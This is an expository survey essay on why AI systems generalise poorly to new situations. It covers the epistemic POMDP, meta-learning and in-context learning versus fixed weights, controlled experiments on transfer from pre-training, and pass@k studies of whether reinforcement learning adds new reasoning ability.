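The imitation theorems assume that the learner trains and acts in the same environment. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption. In its opening example, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in every zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that marks the right enclosure. With enough practice it can learn to read every map in its training zoos perfectly, so ordinary RL teaches it to rely on the map. But it may misread the map in a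 new zoo, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would have done better to look through the windows, even though that was the worse strategy in every zoo where it trained.

The map contains all the information the robot needs, so the environment hides nothing. What the robot lacks is certainty about how to read it. Ghosh and colleagues treat this ignorance as though it were a hidden part of the environment. Many possible environments $M$ agree with the training data $D$ and differ elsewhere, and the agent's beliefs about them form a probability distribution $P(M \mid D)$. Each time the agent starts work, imagine that chance draws one environment from this distribution and does not reveal which. Decision theorists call a problem with hidden facts of this sort a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, and Ghosh and colleagues call this one the epistemic POMDP,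 because the hidden fact is something the agent doesn't know rather than something its sensors miss. The two problems have the same expected result for any policy:

$$J_{\text{POMDP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\,[\,J_M(\pi)\,]$$

The right-hand side is the policy's expected performance in the real environment after training, provided the agent's prior beliefs were sound. Established results about POMDPs then apply. In particular, the best policy generally has to depend on what has happened so far, because earlier events are evidence about which environment the agent is in.

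Consider an agent that has to label a picture and may guess again if it is wrong. Suppose its training leaves it with beliefs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in three labels. (The numbers are invented; the game is from Ghosh and colleagues.) An agent that always gives its top guess succeeds within two tries 50% of the time, because the second try repeats the first. An agent that guesses at random, in proportion to its beliefs, misses a label of probability $p$ twice with probability $(1-p)^2$, so it succeeds with probability

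$$0.5(1-0.5^2) + 0.3(1-0.7^2) + 0.2(1-0.8^2) = 0.60$$

An agent that remembers its first guess and rules it out succeeds 80% of the time.

| Strategy | Success within two tries | Average wrong guesses, with at most 20 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the top guess | 50% | 10 |
| Guess at random by belief | 60% | 2.0 |
| Guess at random by the square root of belief | 58% | 1.9 |
| Rule out wrong guesses | 80% | 0.7 |

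Ghosh and colleagues derive the square-root rule as the best way for an agent with no memory and unlimited tries to minimize wrong guesses. The rule spreads guesses more evenly than the agent's beliefs do, because if an unlikely label is correct and the agent almost never tries it, the agent can fail many times in a row. With two tries and these beliefs, no rule without memory has a success rate above about 61%.

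Ghosh and colleagues ran the game with 10,000 training pictures of clothing and a limit of 20 guesses. On new pictures, an agent trained with DQN, a standard RL algorithm, kept repeating the same wrong label. A variant that guessed at random after its first miss did better, as did one that worked by elimination. All three had performed equally well on the training pictures, where an agent that knows the answers doesn't need a strategy for handling wrong guesses.

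Elimination would not have helped the agents if they had been allowed only one guess. In the example above, the agent that repeats itself and the agent that eliminates both score 50% on the first try. A test that records one answer per question can't distinguish them, though someone who worked with them for an afternoon could. A system can therefore do well on a test and fail in use even if the test questions were unfamiliar.

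The loss can be far larger than in the guessing game. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy can be the best one in nearly all the environments an agent considers possible and still do worse than acting at random. Suppose that pressing a button earns 1 point in 99% of those environments and loses 200 in the rest. Pressing it at every step has an expected loss of 1.01 points per step, and tossing a coin to decide whether to press halves that loss.

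In another of their constructions, button A earns 1 point in one environment and loses 2 in the other, button B does the reverse, and the two environments are equally likely. For an agent without memory, either button loses half a point per step on average, so it should press neither, even though each environment has a button that earns points. An agent with memory can press A once, see whether it earned or lost points, and press the right button from then on. Over ten steps, its expected score is 8.5 points, compared with 0 for the agent without memory.

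These examples show the value of adapting, but the agent adapts without changing any weights. It only needs to remember a guess or the result of pressing a button, and a language model can keep that kind of memory in its context. So the theorem is a strong argument against a system that cannot take account of what has just happened, but for most purposes a deployed language model can.

A model can have information in its context and fail to use it. In Sutskever's story of the two bugs, the user's first complaint is still in the context when the model brings the first bug back. The model behaves much like the agent that repeats its top guess, even though it has the information to do better. Whether a model learns to use its history depends on whether training rewarded it for doing so. RL that grades a single final answer gives it little practice in responding when someone rejects that answer,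 though reasoning at length before answering may teach it to recover from its own mistakes.

Changes in training can also recover some of the loss without adding memory. Ghosh and colleagues trained four game-playing policies together on overlapping samples of the same 200 levels, penalising disagreement between them. They then combined the four into one policy that could still take any action at least one of them favoured. On unseen levels, the combined policy clearly outperformed PPO, a standard method, in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. When they cut the training set for a maze game to 50 levels, PPO's policy did worse on new mazes than the random policy it had started from, while the combined policy avoided that decline. The combined policy did not change after training either, so at least some failures on new problems come from how developers train a policy rather than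 from its being fixed.

### Learning how to learn

Meta-learning trains a network across many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. During training, the weights change slowly, over thousands of tasks. Within each task, the network sees the history of its own observations and results, and it scores better if it uses them well. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the network can still improve at a task as its history grows.

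A small example shows why this works. Suppose the training tasks are coins, half of which land heads 80% of the time and half 20%. The network reads a run of tosses and predicts the next one, with the ordinary next-token loss. The prediction with the lowest expected loss is

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t) = \sum_z p(z \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\; p(x_{t+1} \mid z)$$

where $z$ is the kind of coin. The first factor is the probability of each kind given the tosses so far, as Bayes' rule would compute it. A network that has fully learned the task must therefore behave as though it were updating its beliefs. Before any toss it gives heads a probability of 50%. After two heads, the probability that this is an 80% coin has risen to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, and the network gives heads 76%. It has learned something about this coin with no change to its weights.

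If the same network is given a fair coin, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about eight, which puts the odds at roughly 65,000 to 1 in favour of one false hypothesis over the other. More tosses make the network more confident but no more accurate. If the training coins had instead included every possible bias equally often, the best prediction for the chance of heads on the next toss, after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, would have been $(h+1)/(n+2)$. For a fair coin, this approaches 50% as the tosses accumulate, even if no training coin was exactly fair.

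So meta-learning can in principle answer the fixed-weights claim, but only if the new task resembles the training tasks closely enough for the network to have the right hypothesis available. Amodei's hope that many varied RL environments will produce general ability depends on meeting this condition for most work. Pre-training may already help, because each document is a small task of its own. For example, when a page introduces an unusual notation and then uses it, a network that picks up the notation as it reads predicts the rest of the page better. Nobody can list the hypotheses that a language model acquires in this way, so the condition is very hard to check.

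Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) base advice for developers on the epistemic POMDP in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that if a policy will get more information in use, training should teach it to remember what has happened, keep some probability on uncertain actions, and revise its choices when an action fails. Conventional offline RL instead steers a policy away from actions that the training data do not cover, because their outcomes are unknown. Ni and colleagues consider this the wrong aim for such a policy.

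The worry about uncertain actions also applies to later training. If a policy gives a useful action a probability of 1 in 10,000, a batch of 16 attempts has only about a 0.16% chance of including that action for RL to reinforce. Caution before release can therefore make later learning harder, whether or not the weights can still change.

Ni and colleagues distinguish four ways a policy can adapt after training. It can respond to its history, as in in-context learning, search through imagined futures before it acts, adjust its weights temporarily for the current task, or update them permanently. Strictly speaking, fixed weights rule out only permanent updates, but current chatbots do not make temporary ones either. Ni and colleagues grant that in-context learning may not be enough when the real environment differs substantially from anything the training data suggested, as in the fair coin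 example. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors* is a position paper that supports adaptable policies with argument and earlier results rather than a new experiment.

### Can notes do the work of weights?

Some critics think meta-learning fails for any learning that goes deep. In their thought experiment, a language model's training text contains no linear algebra and nothing that depends on it. After training, someone puts several linear algebra textbooks into the model's context and asks hard questions that the books don't answer directly. The critics predict the model would fail, however long its context, while a person with the same books and a few months would succeed.

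Their reason is that ideas in linear algebra build on one another, while the model's weights stay fixed as it reads. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without first understanding what it means to multiply a vector by a matrix, which itself takes some practice. The student's brain changes as she works, so by the third chapter she no longer struggles with the first. Because the model's weights don't change, it has to interpret the unfamiliar material again for every token it produces.

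Transformers, the networks behind nearly all large language models, have a further limit. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed for the current token and earlier ones. In a 60-layer network, the longest chain of dependent steps between a textbook in the context and the next token is therefore about 60, however long the context is. A longer context allows more parallel computation but not a longer chain. If understanding eigenvectors from scratch takes more dependent steps than that, the network cannot do it in a single pass.

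Defenders reply that models don't have to solve a problem in a single pass. When a model writes out its reasoning, the top layer's output becomes a token that goes back in at the bottom layer. In a model with about 60 layers, a thousand tokens of reasoning allow a chain of about 60,000 layers. The number of layers is then no longer much of a theoretical limit on what a fixed network can compute.

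The critics answer that the model's written working is only more text, and that if the model couldn't understand the textbook in one pass, it won't understand its own notes on it in one pass either. This objection has some merit. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries less than 17 bits, while each layer passes on thousands of numbers, so written notes are a narrow channel for a half-formed idea. A person's notes have the same drawback, but the person has changed by the time they reread them.

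But some explanations are clearly easier to read than others, and this answer treats them all as about equally hard. A model could write several explanations of a matrix, keep the one that lets it solve exercises, and build the next idea on that. It could use analogies to things it has already learned. RL over long sessions could reward it for writing notes that are easy to use in later passes. Later tokens can also draw on the intermediate results for earlier ones, so the model doesn't have to put everything it has worked out into words. Whether any of this would be efficient enough to get through a linear algebra course depends on how actual networks behave, and the argument from layers doesn't settle it.

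The critics also consider a network trained on records of a game-playing program as it improves from random moves to expert play over millions of updates. An ideal imitator, able to consider every possible program, would eventually work out the learning rule behind the records and could run it to surpass the best play in them. A transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes using only temporary activity in a fixed network. The critics accept that it could copy a few steps of learning, but they think the only practical way to get the results of millions of steps is to carry them out.

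That seems right if the goal is to reproduce a particular learning process, but a deployed system rarely needs to do that. The coin-predicting network learns about each coin as well as its hypotheses allow without simulating another network's weight updates. Much professional work also needs few ideas that are missing from trillions of tokens of text, so a model mostly has to work out which of the ideas it knows apply. The critics' case is strongest for a system meant to develop a new science on its own over many years, with each discovery depending on the last.

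The obvious experiment is to hold a subject out of the training text and then try to teach it to the model through the context. Removing linear algebra by topic would be difficult, because so much of physics, statistics and computing relies on it. A cleaner method is to train only on text from before a certain date. Arthur Cayley published his theory of matrices in 1858, so a model trained on text from before 1840 could not have read it.

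Either result would need careful interpretation. A model that succeeded might already have had much of the subject in its training text, because mathematicians were using determinants and solving systems of equations by elimination long before 1840. A failure could come from the model being weak in general, since there is far less text from before 1840 than a modern model trains on. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to teach the same model a similarly difficult subject that did appear in its training text and compare the results. It would also help to teach the model invented concepts in stages, each defined in terms of the one before, and see how far it gets with and without room for written working. Brown and colleagues' test with a single made-up word covers only the first stage.

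### When the world keeps changing

The disagreement about linear algebra concerns fixed material, whereas *Position*, the 2026 paper that contrasts "train-then-fix" with continual RL, bases its argument on a changing world. It accepts that fixed policies are sometimes enough. Programmers have solved checkers, so a program with the full solution has nothing left to learn, and the systems that beat champions at Go and the video game Dota 2 played with frozen policies in games whose rules did not change. The paper's thesis is that an agent should never stop learning in what it calls measurable deployment, where the environment is too complex for the agent's capacity or training budget but a reward signal still arrives after release.

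The paper gives four sources of change. The agent's own actions can change its environment, as when a recommendation system shifts its users' tastes. Conditions can change for outside reasons, such as the seasons or wear in a robot's joints. The people in charge can revise the goal. And the agent will encounter situations that its training didn't include.

Not all of these changes require new weights. A new safety rule, like a new tax rule, can go into the context. A controller with memory can detect that a joint has become stiff and push harder, if it was trained on joints of varying stiffness. In the mathematical framework that *Position* adopts, an agent is a function from its whole history to its next action, and a network with fixed weights that reads its whole history is such a function. Change in the world is a reason to keep adapting, but the framework alone doesn't determine where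 the adaptation has to happen.

Limited capacity is the missing step, as it was for Javed. No real network can read its whole history. If a job generates 50,000 tokens of relevant material a day, a context of a million tokens is full after 20 days, and from then on some material must be dropped, summarised or stored elsewhere. Weight updates and searchable notes are both ways to compress a long history. Which works better for a given job is a practical question on which theory offers little guidance.

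The paper's examples of continual RL in commercial use are Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, and Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders. Cursor Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions programmers accept. Each cycle of release and data collection takes its developers an hour and a half to two hours. Lyft's system updates its estimates as matches succeed or fail. Both companies reported gains, but both receive rewards quickly and in enormous quantities. A model that gives advice on a court case gets feedback that is neither quick nor plentiful. Control is also a concern, even with good feedback. Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they ran extensive experiments before using the system everywhere.

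Cursor Tab also shows that frequent retraining can come close to continual learning. Its developers release new weights as other developers do, but much more often. Suppose that 1% of a model's correct answers go out of date each week. A model replaced every 26 weeks will be about 13% out of date on average, and one replaced daily less than 0.1%. A fast enough release cycle would therefore make the fixed-weights claim largely irrelevant for changes that affect everyone. It would help much less with one customer's habits, because a central update trained on everyone's data doesn't specifically target them.

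## Controlled experiments on what pre-training carries over

Theory does not settle how well real networks transfer what they learn, and outsiders can't test this cleanly on commercial models because they don't know what those models trained on. Some researchers therefore build the training data themselves, train a network on it, and then set problems that they know the data left out. Most of these networks are far smaller than a commercial model and most of the data are artificial, but the researchers can define exactly what makes a problem unfamiliar.

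### Orbits without Newton

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts the motion of planets has learned the physics behind it. They simulated 10 million solar systems, recorded the planets' positions as 20 billion tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions were close to perfect on solar systems outside the training data. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that each planet stays where it is.

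They then fine-tuned the network to output the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law gives this force as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A network that had organised what it knew about orbits around this law should need only a few examples of forces to predict the rest. Vafa and colleagues gave it the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits of our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

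Next they fine-tuned it on about 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to look for the law its predictions followed. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. None resembled Newton's, and three did not include distance. As a check, they ran the same search on an "oracle", a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities and copied the answers of the two most similar known cases. The search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

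The five formulas are weaker evidence than they seem. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, so if a network's predictions are merely bad, the formula will change from sample to sample even if the network doesn't contain five laws. The comparison with the oracle is also uneven, because the force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, while its path hardly does. The planets' masses in these simulations varied by a factor of up to 10,000, so no network could infer the size of the force from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data.

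Their other results are harder to explain away. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces along each orbit to remove the effect of mass, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the two paths together do reveal the masses. The search then returned $F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$, which is still wrong, although it grows with one of the masses and shrinks with distance, as it should.

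So the network predicted very well but had not learned Newton's law in a form it could use for a new task. This supports the transfer claim, though in the orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues compared the network only with the oracle, not with a network that had no earlier training. They made that second comparison for the board game Othello. A transformer trained on 20 million games chose a legal move 99.9% of the time. They then trained it, and an identical network with no earlier training, to answer new questions about the board.

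| New question | No earlier training | Trained on Othello games |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more pieces? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more pieces in the top half or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more pieces along the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

What the network learned by predicting moves clearly transferred. But other tests in the same paper showed that it tended to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same legal moves. It had learned roughly as much about the board as it needed to predict moves. Much of that was useful for other questions, but it also lacked some information that would have helped answer them.

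Learning to predict observations may not reveal the underlying rule, even with unlimited data. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, give the example of an object circling a centre at distance 1. The pull toward the centre could follow an inverse-square law, like gravity, or grow in proportion to distance, like a spring's. With suitable units, both laws produce the same circle at the same speed, so a perfect recording of any length fits both. If the object is instead released from rest at distance 2, it accelerates at 1/4 under gravity and at 2 under the spring, so someone can tell the laws apart by repeating the release, even if the measurements are noisy.

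Vafa and colleagues' simulated orbits were more informative than this because they included ellipses of many shapes, which rule out the spring. But a network can predict them all without computing a force, by fitting an ellipse and continuing the curve, as Kepler did. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found signs that transformers do this. They trained networks on simulated orbits, varied how many past positions the networks could use, and measured how accurately a linear formula could recover various quantities from the networks' internal activity. With 100 positions, the formula recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less precisely (about 0.9). With only two positions, $R^2$ was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force.

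The ellipse-fitting networks also made better predictions, because a long record smooths out noise. Training on prediction therefore gave Kepler's method some advantage over Newton's. Liu and colleagues attribute another part of the original failure to how Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. Vafa's team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it never fully did.

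This makes the failure look like the result of design choices that a developer could change. In their repair, however, Liu and colleagues gave every sun the same pull. The suns in the original experiment varied in mass, and two positions are not enough to work out an unknown pull. They also only speculate that a network that represents Newton's forces internally would do better in situations outside its training.

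### New combinations of practised steps

The orbit network had to produce a new kind of answer. A milder test uses only operations the network has practised and changes how they are combined. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues did this for chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Each problem has a short string of letters and a list of operations. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The network writes the result of the first operation and then the final answer.

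| Pairs practised | Pair tested | Working correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–shift | shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |

The network made no mistakes on pairs it had practised. In the first row of the table, it did the first shift correctly every time but then almost always gave a wrong answer. In the second row, it did the operations in the order it had practised, and its answers were right only because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result.

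The first result has a simple explanation. In the three practised pairs, whenever a shift came first, a rotation came second, so a network that learned "after a shift, rotate" and ignored the second instruction would have made no mistakes in training. On shift–shift problems, that rule gives the right answer only for strings that rotating and shifting change in the same way, such as ANAN. There are 26 of these among the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or 0.006%, which rounds to the score in the table.

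So the network failed to transfer, but nothing in its training favoured the intended rule over the shortcut. Adding shift–shift examples, about 15 in every 100,000, was generally enough for a network to learn a new pair. Zhao and colleagues call such fine-tuning a patch, because each new kind of problem would need its own. That is fair, and Patel makes much the same complaint about the macrophages. It is equally fair to say that a network that needs so few examples had already learned most of what the task requires. For the fixed-weights claim, this means that a small change to the weights would repair the failure, but it doesn't establish whether putting the same few examples in the context would also repair it.

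Zhao and colleagues also changed the length of the problems. A network trained only on four-letter strings scored 100% on those and 0% on strings of two, three, five or six letters. It tended to write four-letter answers whatever the input. Accuracy also fell steadily as they changed the format by inserting, deleting or replacing more tokens in the question. But some of these edits also changed the length of the problem. For example, deleting one of two operations turns a two-step problem into a one-step problem.

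They back up these results with a theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

$R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected loss on test problems, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on the $n$ training problems, and $B$ is the largest possible loss on any problem. $\Delta$ runs from 0, when training and test problems come from the same source, to 1, when they have nothing in common. The bound loosens as the two sources move apart, as the transfer claim would suggest, but it is only an upper limit. If none of the test problems could have come up in training, $\Delta$ is 1 and the theorem guarantees only that the loss will be no more than about $2B$, twice the largest possible loss, which is true whether the network solves all of the new problems or none of them.

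### What variety changes

A similar experiment had nearly the opposite outcome. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) trains models on string operations such as reversing, rotating and removing duplicates. Each time, one operation appeared in training only as a single-step problem, while the others also appeared in longer chains. The models still kept high accuracy on chains of up to nine steps that included that operation, whichever one it was. Models that had to answer without writing out the steps did poorly throughout.

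The difference most likely comes from what the training contained. The networks that failed on shift–shift had been trained on each operation only within three fixed pairs. Here the models had been trained on the missing operation by itself and on chains of other operations, so a rule like "after a shift, rotate" would not have worked. Models trained only on single steps managed some combinations but got worse as the chains grew longer, while those trained on chains of three steps, or of three and five, did well on longer ones. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports a similar extension to longer chains after RL.

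*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) compares narrow and varied data more directly. On a uniform set of problems, a small transformer learned the combinations it practised but stayed at 0% accuracy on new ones throughout training. On a more diverse set, its accuracy on new combinations rose during training. But accuracy also depended on how many of the new combinations were equivalent to practised ones, meaning roughly that they turn the same input into the same output, as rotate–shift and shift–rotate do. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore come from new combinations that perform functions the model had already practised.

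More data of the same kind is a poor substitute for more varied data. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tests image models on combinations of concepts missing from their training, as if a model had seen red squares and blue circles and then had to recognise a red circle. Accuracy on the new combinations was 27% to 95% lower. Adding more images of the combinations already covered did not solve the problem. Adding more concepts helped, even with the same total number of images, and so did covering more of the possible combinations.

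Language follows a similar pattern. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) finds that small transformers generalise easily to a new word in a familiar sentence structure but with difficulty to a new structure, and that more diverse linguistic types in the training data improve generalisation. To find where in the network such an effect arises, *Facts in Stats* (2025) copied one component from a well-trained network into a fresh one, froze it, and trained the rest on data with little variety. The fresh network then learned faster, which suggests that narrow data hold back some parts of a network more than others.

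More kinds of example can therefore raise $b$, the accuracy on unfamiliar problems in the earlier test-score formula. The experiments support Amodei on the direction of the effect, but they don't show how much variety a real job requires, because the researchers always knew the full list of parts and could choose the variety the test would need.

### Procedures in ordinary text

Real pre-training text is far more varied than strings of letters, and nobody arranges it to teach particular operations. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024) examined what two language models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, learn from such text. For each of a set of questions, they estimated which documents in a 2.5-billion-token sample of the models' pre-training data had most influenced each model's output.

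Different documents mostly influenced the answers to different factual questions, as expected if a model must have read a fact to answer a question about it. For simple mathematical problems, a document that influenced one answer often had a similar effect on answers to other questions of the same type. The most influential documents often showed how to get a solution, with a formula or a piece of code. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying a procedure learned from many examples rather than looking up answers.

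Both sides can use this finding. The models applied a method to new numbers, which is the least demanding kind of transfer. But the helpful documents contained a similar form of reasoning, so the training did cover the method. These results give no reason to expect success on a problem that needs a procedure no document demonstrates. They are also estimates of influence, based on a sample of the training text and three simple tasks, for models from 2024 or earlier.

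A stronger test of transfer is to add something to the training and measure the difference. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) first trains language models on abstract data generated by simple algorithms, and only then on ordinary language, code or mathematics. The early exercises improved the later training in several of these fields, and they also helped larger models. Since the exercises contain no facts about the world, whatever carried over must have been some general skill in handling sequences. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) finds that particular kinds of exercise improve particular abilities, so what carries over is not a single skill that improves everything.

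### Whether size makes up the difference

The main doubt about this evidence is whether we can learn much about frontier models from small networks. The orbit network had about a sixtieth as many weights as Ruis and colleagues' smaller model, which is itself small by current standards, and it was trained only on planetary orbits. A large language model trained on text that explains Newton's laws may not need to rediscover them. Vafa and colleagues did test three commercial models from 2025 on a small version of the force problem, without telling them that the numbers were forces, and most of the results were poor.

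Increasing model size alone has helped little when the training data is narrow, at least within the range researchers have tried. *COGITAO* (2025), which tests models on visual puzzles, finds no noticeable improvement on new combinations as models grow from 1 million to 25 million weights, though it cites other work suggesting that size does help. Zhao and colleagues trained networks with 62,000 to 3 billion weights. The larger ones needed less training to master familiar problems but failed in the same way on unfamiliar ones.

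Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two fully pre-trained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on their letter problems. On new combinations, LLaMA scored 8.5% and Qwen, which has nearly twice as many weights, scored 0.01%. After fine-tuning on only two-step problems, both scored 100% on those but close to zero on problems with one step or three, despite having been pre-trained on a large part of the internet.

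But the fine-tuning was very narrow. It ran for 24,000 updates of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples in a rigid format. Before fine-tuning, the models' answers to these problems were random. Such heavy practice may teach a model to reproduce the format and to stop using abilities it already had. The result is therefore better evidence about the risks of narrow fine-tuning than about what broad pre-training carries over.

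Language models trained only on old text come closer to testing broad pre-training with a known gap. The largest described so far is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford present in *Introducing talkie* (2026). It has 13 billion weights and, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), was trained on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, patents and other historical text. All of this text predates 1931, so none of it should mention a programming language. According to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026), the team put a few example programs in talkie's context and then gave it problems in Python. In one problem, the team gave talkie a function that encodes a message with a rotation cipher, the same operation as "rotate" above, and talkie had to write the decoder.

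This tests the transfer claim and the fixed-weights claim together, because talkie has to learn the new language from its context. The cipher problem is an easy case, though. Rotation ciphers go back to Julius Caesar, so the idea was available in the old text and only the notation was new. The decoder is also nearly a copy of the encoder with the direction reversed. A problem that needs an idea from after 1930 would be a harder test.

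Such experiments also depend on keeping later knowledge out of the training text, but a modern preface or a wrongly dated document can let it in. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for this with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, since a model with knowledge of an event after its cutoff has probably been trained on newer text. The historical models it tests are worse at predicting descriptions of events from around their cutoff dates onwards, which suggests that most later knowledge was kept out. Leakage is a smaller risk for programming than for history, because a stray preface might mention the Second World War but is unlikely to teach a model Python.

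## Controlled experiments on what reinforcement learning adds

RL raised DeepSeek's model from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME problems. The model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may already have been able to solve most of them once in every twenty or fifty attempts, and RL made it do so routinely. If RL teaches new ways to solve problems, Amodei has some reason to hope that enough varied RL will produce general ability. If RL only increases how often the model finds solutions it could already find, pre-training limits what it can solve, and later practice mainly improves its scores on the kinds of problem it practised.

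### Counting what a model can solve at all

Researchers try to separate these possibilities with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. They draw $n$ answers, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $m$ correct ones and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one. With one correct answer among four and $k = 2$, three of the six possible pairs don't include it, so pass@2 is 50%. Treating 1/4 as the true success rate would give $1 - 0.75^2$, or 44%, but this method underestimates pass@k on average. A model's pass@k on a test is the average over the problems.

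A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 2%, a pass@16 of 28% and a pass@256 of about 99%. Pass@$k$ with a large $k$ therefore captures rare successes that barely affect pass@1. Suppose a base model can solve 80% of the problems on a test, each in 5% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 4% and its pass@256 is about 80%. After RL it can solve only 60% of the problems, but each in 70% of its attempts, so its pass@1 rises to 42% while its pass@256 falls to 60%. The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve a quarter of the problems that the base model could.

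### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The models tested on mathematics had 7 to 32 billion weights. The RL-trained versions did better at $k = 1$, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them on every test. On one set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$.

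Yue and colleagues also ran RL on 2,000 competition problems. During training, pass@1 on those problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six RL algorithms gave similar results, and each left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Part of the drop in pass@256 came from less varied answers, but making the trained model sample more randomly recovered only some of the loss. They conclude that current RL makes a model more efficient at finding solutions the base model could already reach, and adds no fundamentally new reasoning.

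One of their supporting arguments is weak. On only two problems, they measured how predictable the RL-trained model's answers were to the base model, using average loss per token, and found them well within the range of the base model's own answers. But a solution can be routine apart from one decisive step. If the base model gives that step a probability of one in a million, the step adds about 13.8 to the total loss, which raises the average over 1,000 tokens by only 0.014. The average would barely show that the base model is extremely unlikely to produce the solution.

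The pass@k results themselves are harder to dismiss, because lucky guessing seems unlikely to explain them. Guessing was a concern because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model picking at random would hit a given answer within 256 tries about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model had one to 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out an unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. These samples are small, but the pass@k pattern also held in programming, where passing every test case by luck is close to impossible.

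A better objection is that training may have been too short. One of the programming models had trained for only 832 steps, compared with DeepSeek's 10,400, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would eventually overtake the base model. *ProRL* (2025) argued that prolonged RL does make some previously unreachable problems solvable. But a long run may stall because of its settings before it reaches the limit of what RL can do. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), extending one run with the same settings made scores on programming problems fall sharply, and other runs stopped improving. The training method discouraged the model from moving too far from an earlier copy of itself, called the reference policy. The remedy was to replace that copy and restart the optimiser.

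Critics also point out that if the pre-training text included the test problems with their solutions, a base model could reach a high pass@256 from memory, and RL would have little left to add. This is less likely for some of the programming problems, which dated from August 2024 to January 2025. But the objection applies even without leaked problems, because RL cannot raise pass@256 much on any problem that the base model already solves in 2% of its attempts. A test of whether RL teaches something new needs problems that the base model fails to solve even with many tries.

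### How much of the gain is familiarity

A base model may also score badly because it hasn't practised taking the test. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) tried to remove this disadvantage. They trained each model briefly with RL on one question with a known answer, then on the test's own questions without the answers. The second stage rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often.

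Before this, versions of a 7-billion-weight mathematics model fine-tuned with supervised learning or RL scored an average of 27 points above the base model in published results. Afterwards the difference almost disappeared. Models trained on the written solutions of a much stronger model, a method called distillation, were among the exceptions that kept their lead. Yue and colleagues had seen a similar contrast, since a distilled model stayed clearly above its base model at every $k$ they tried.

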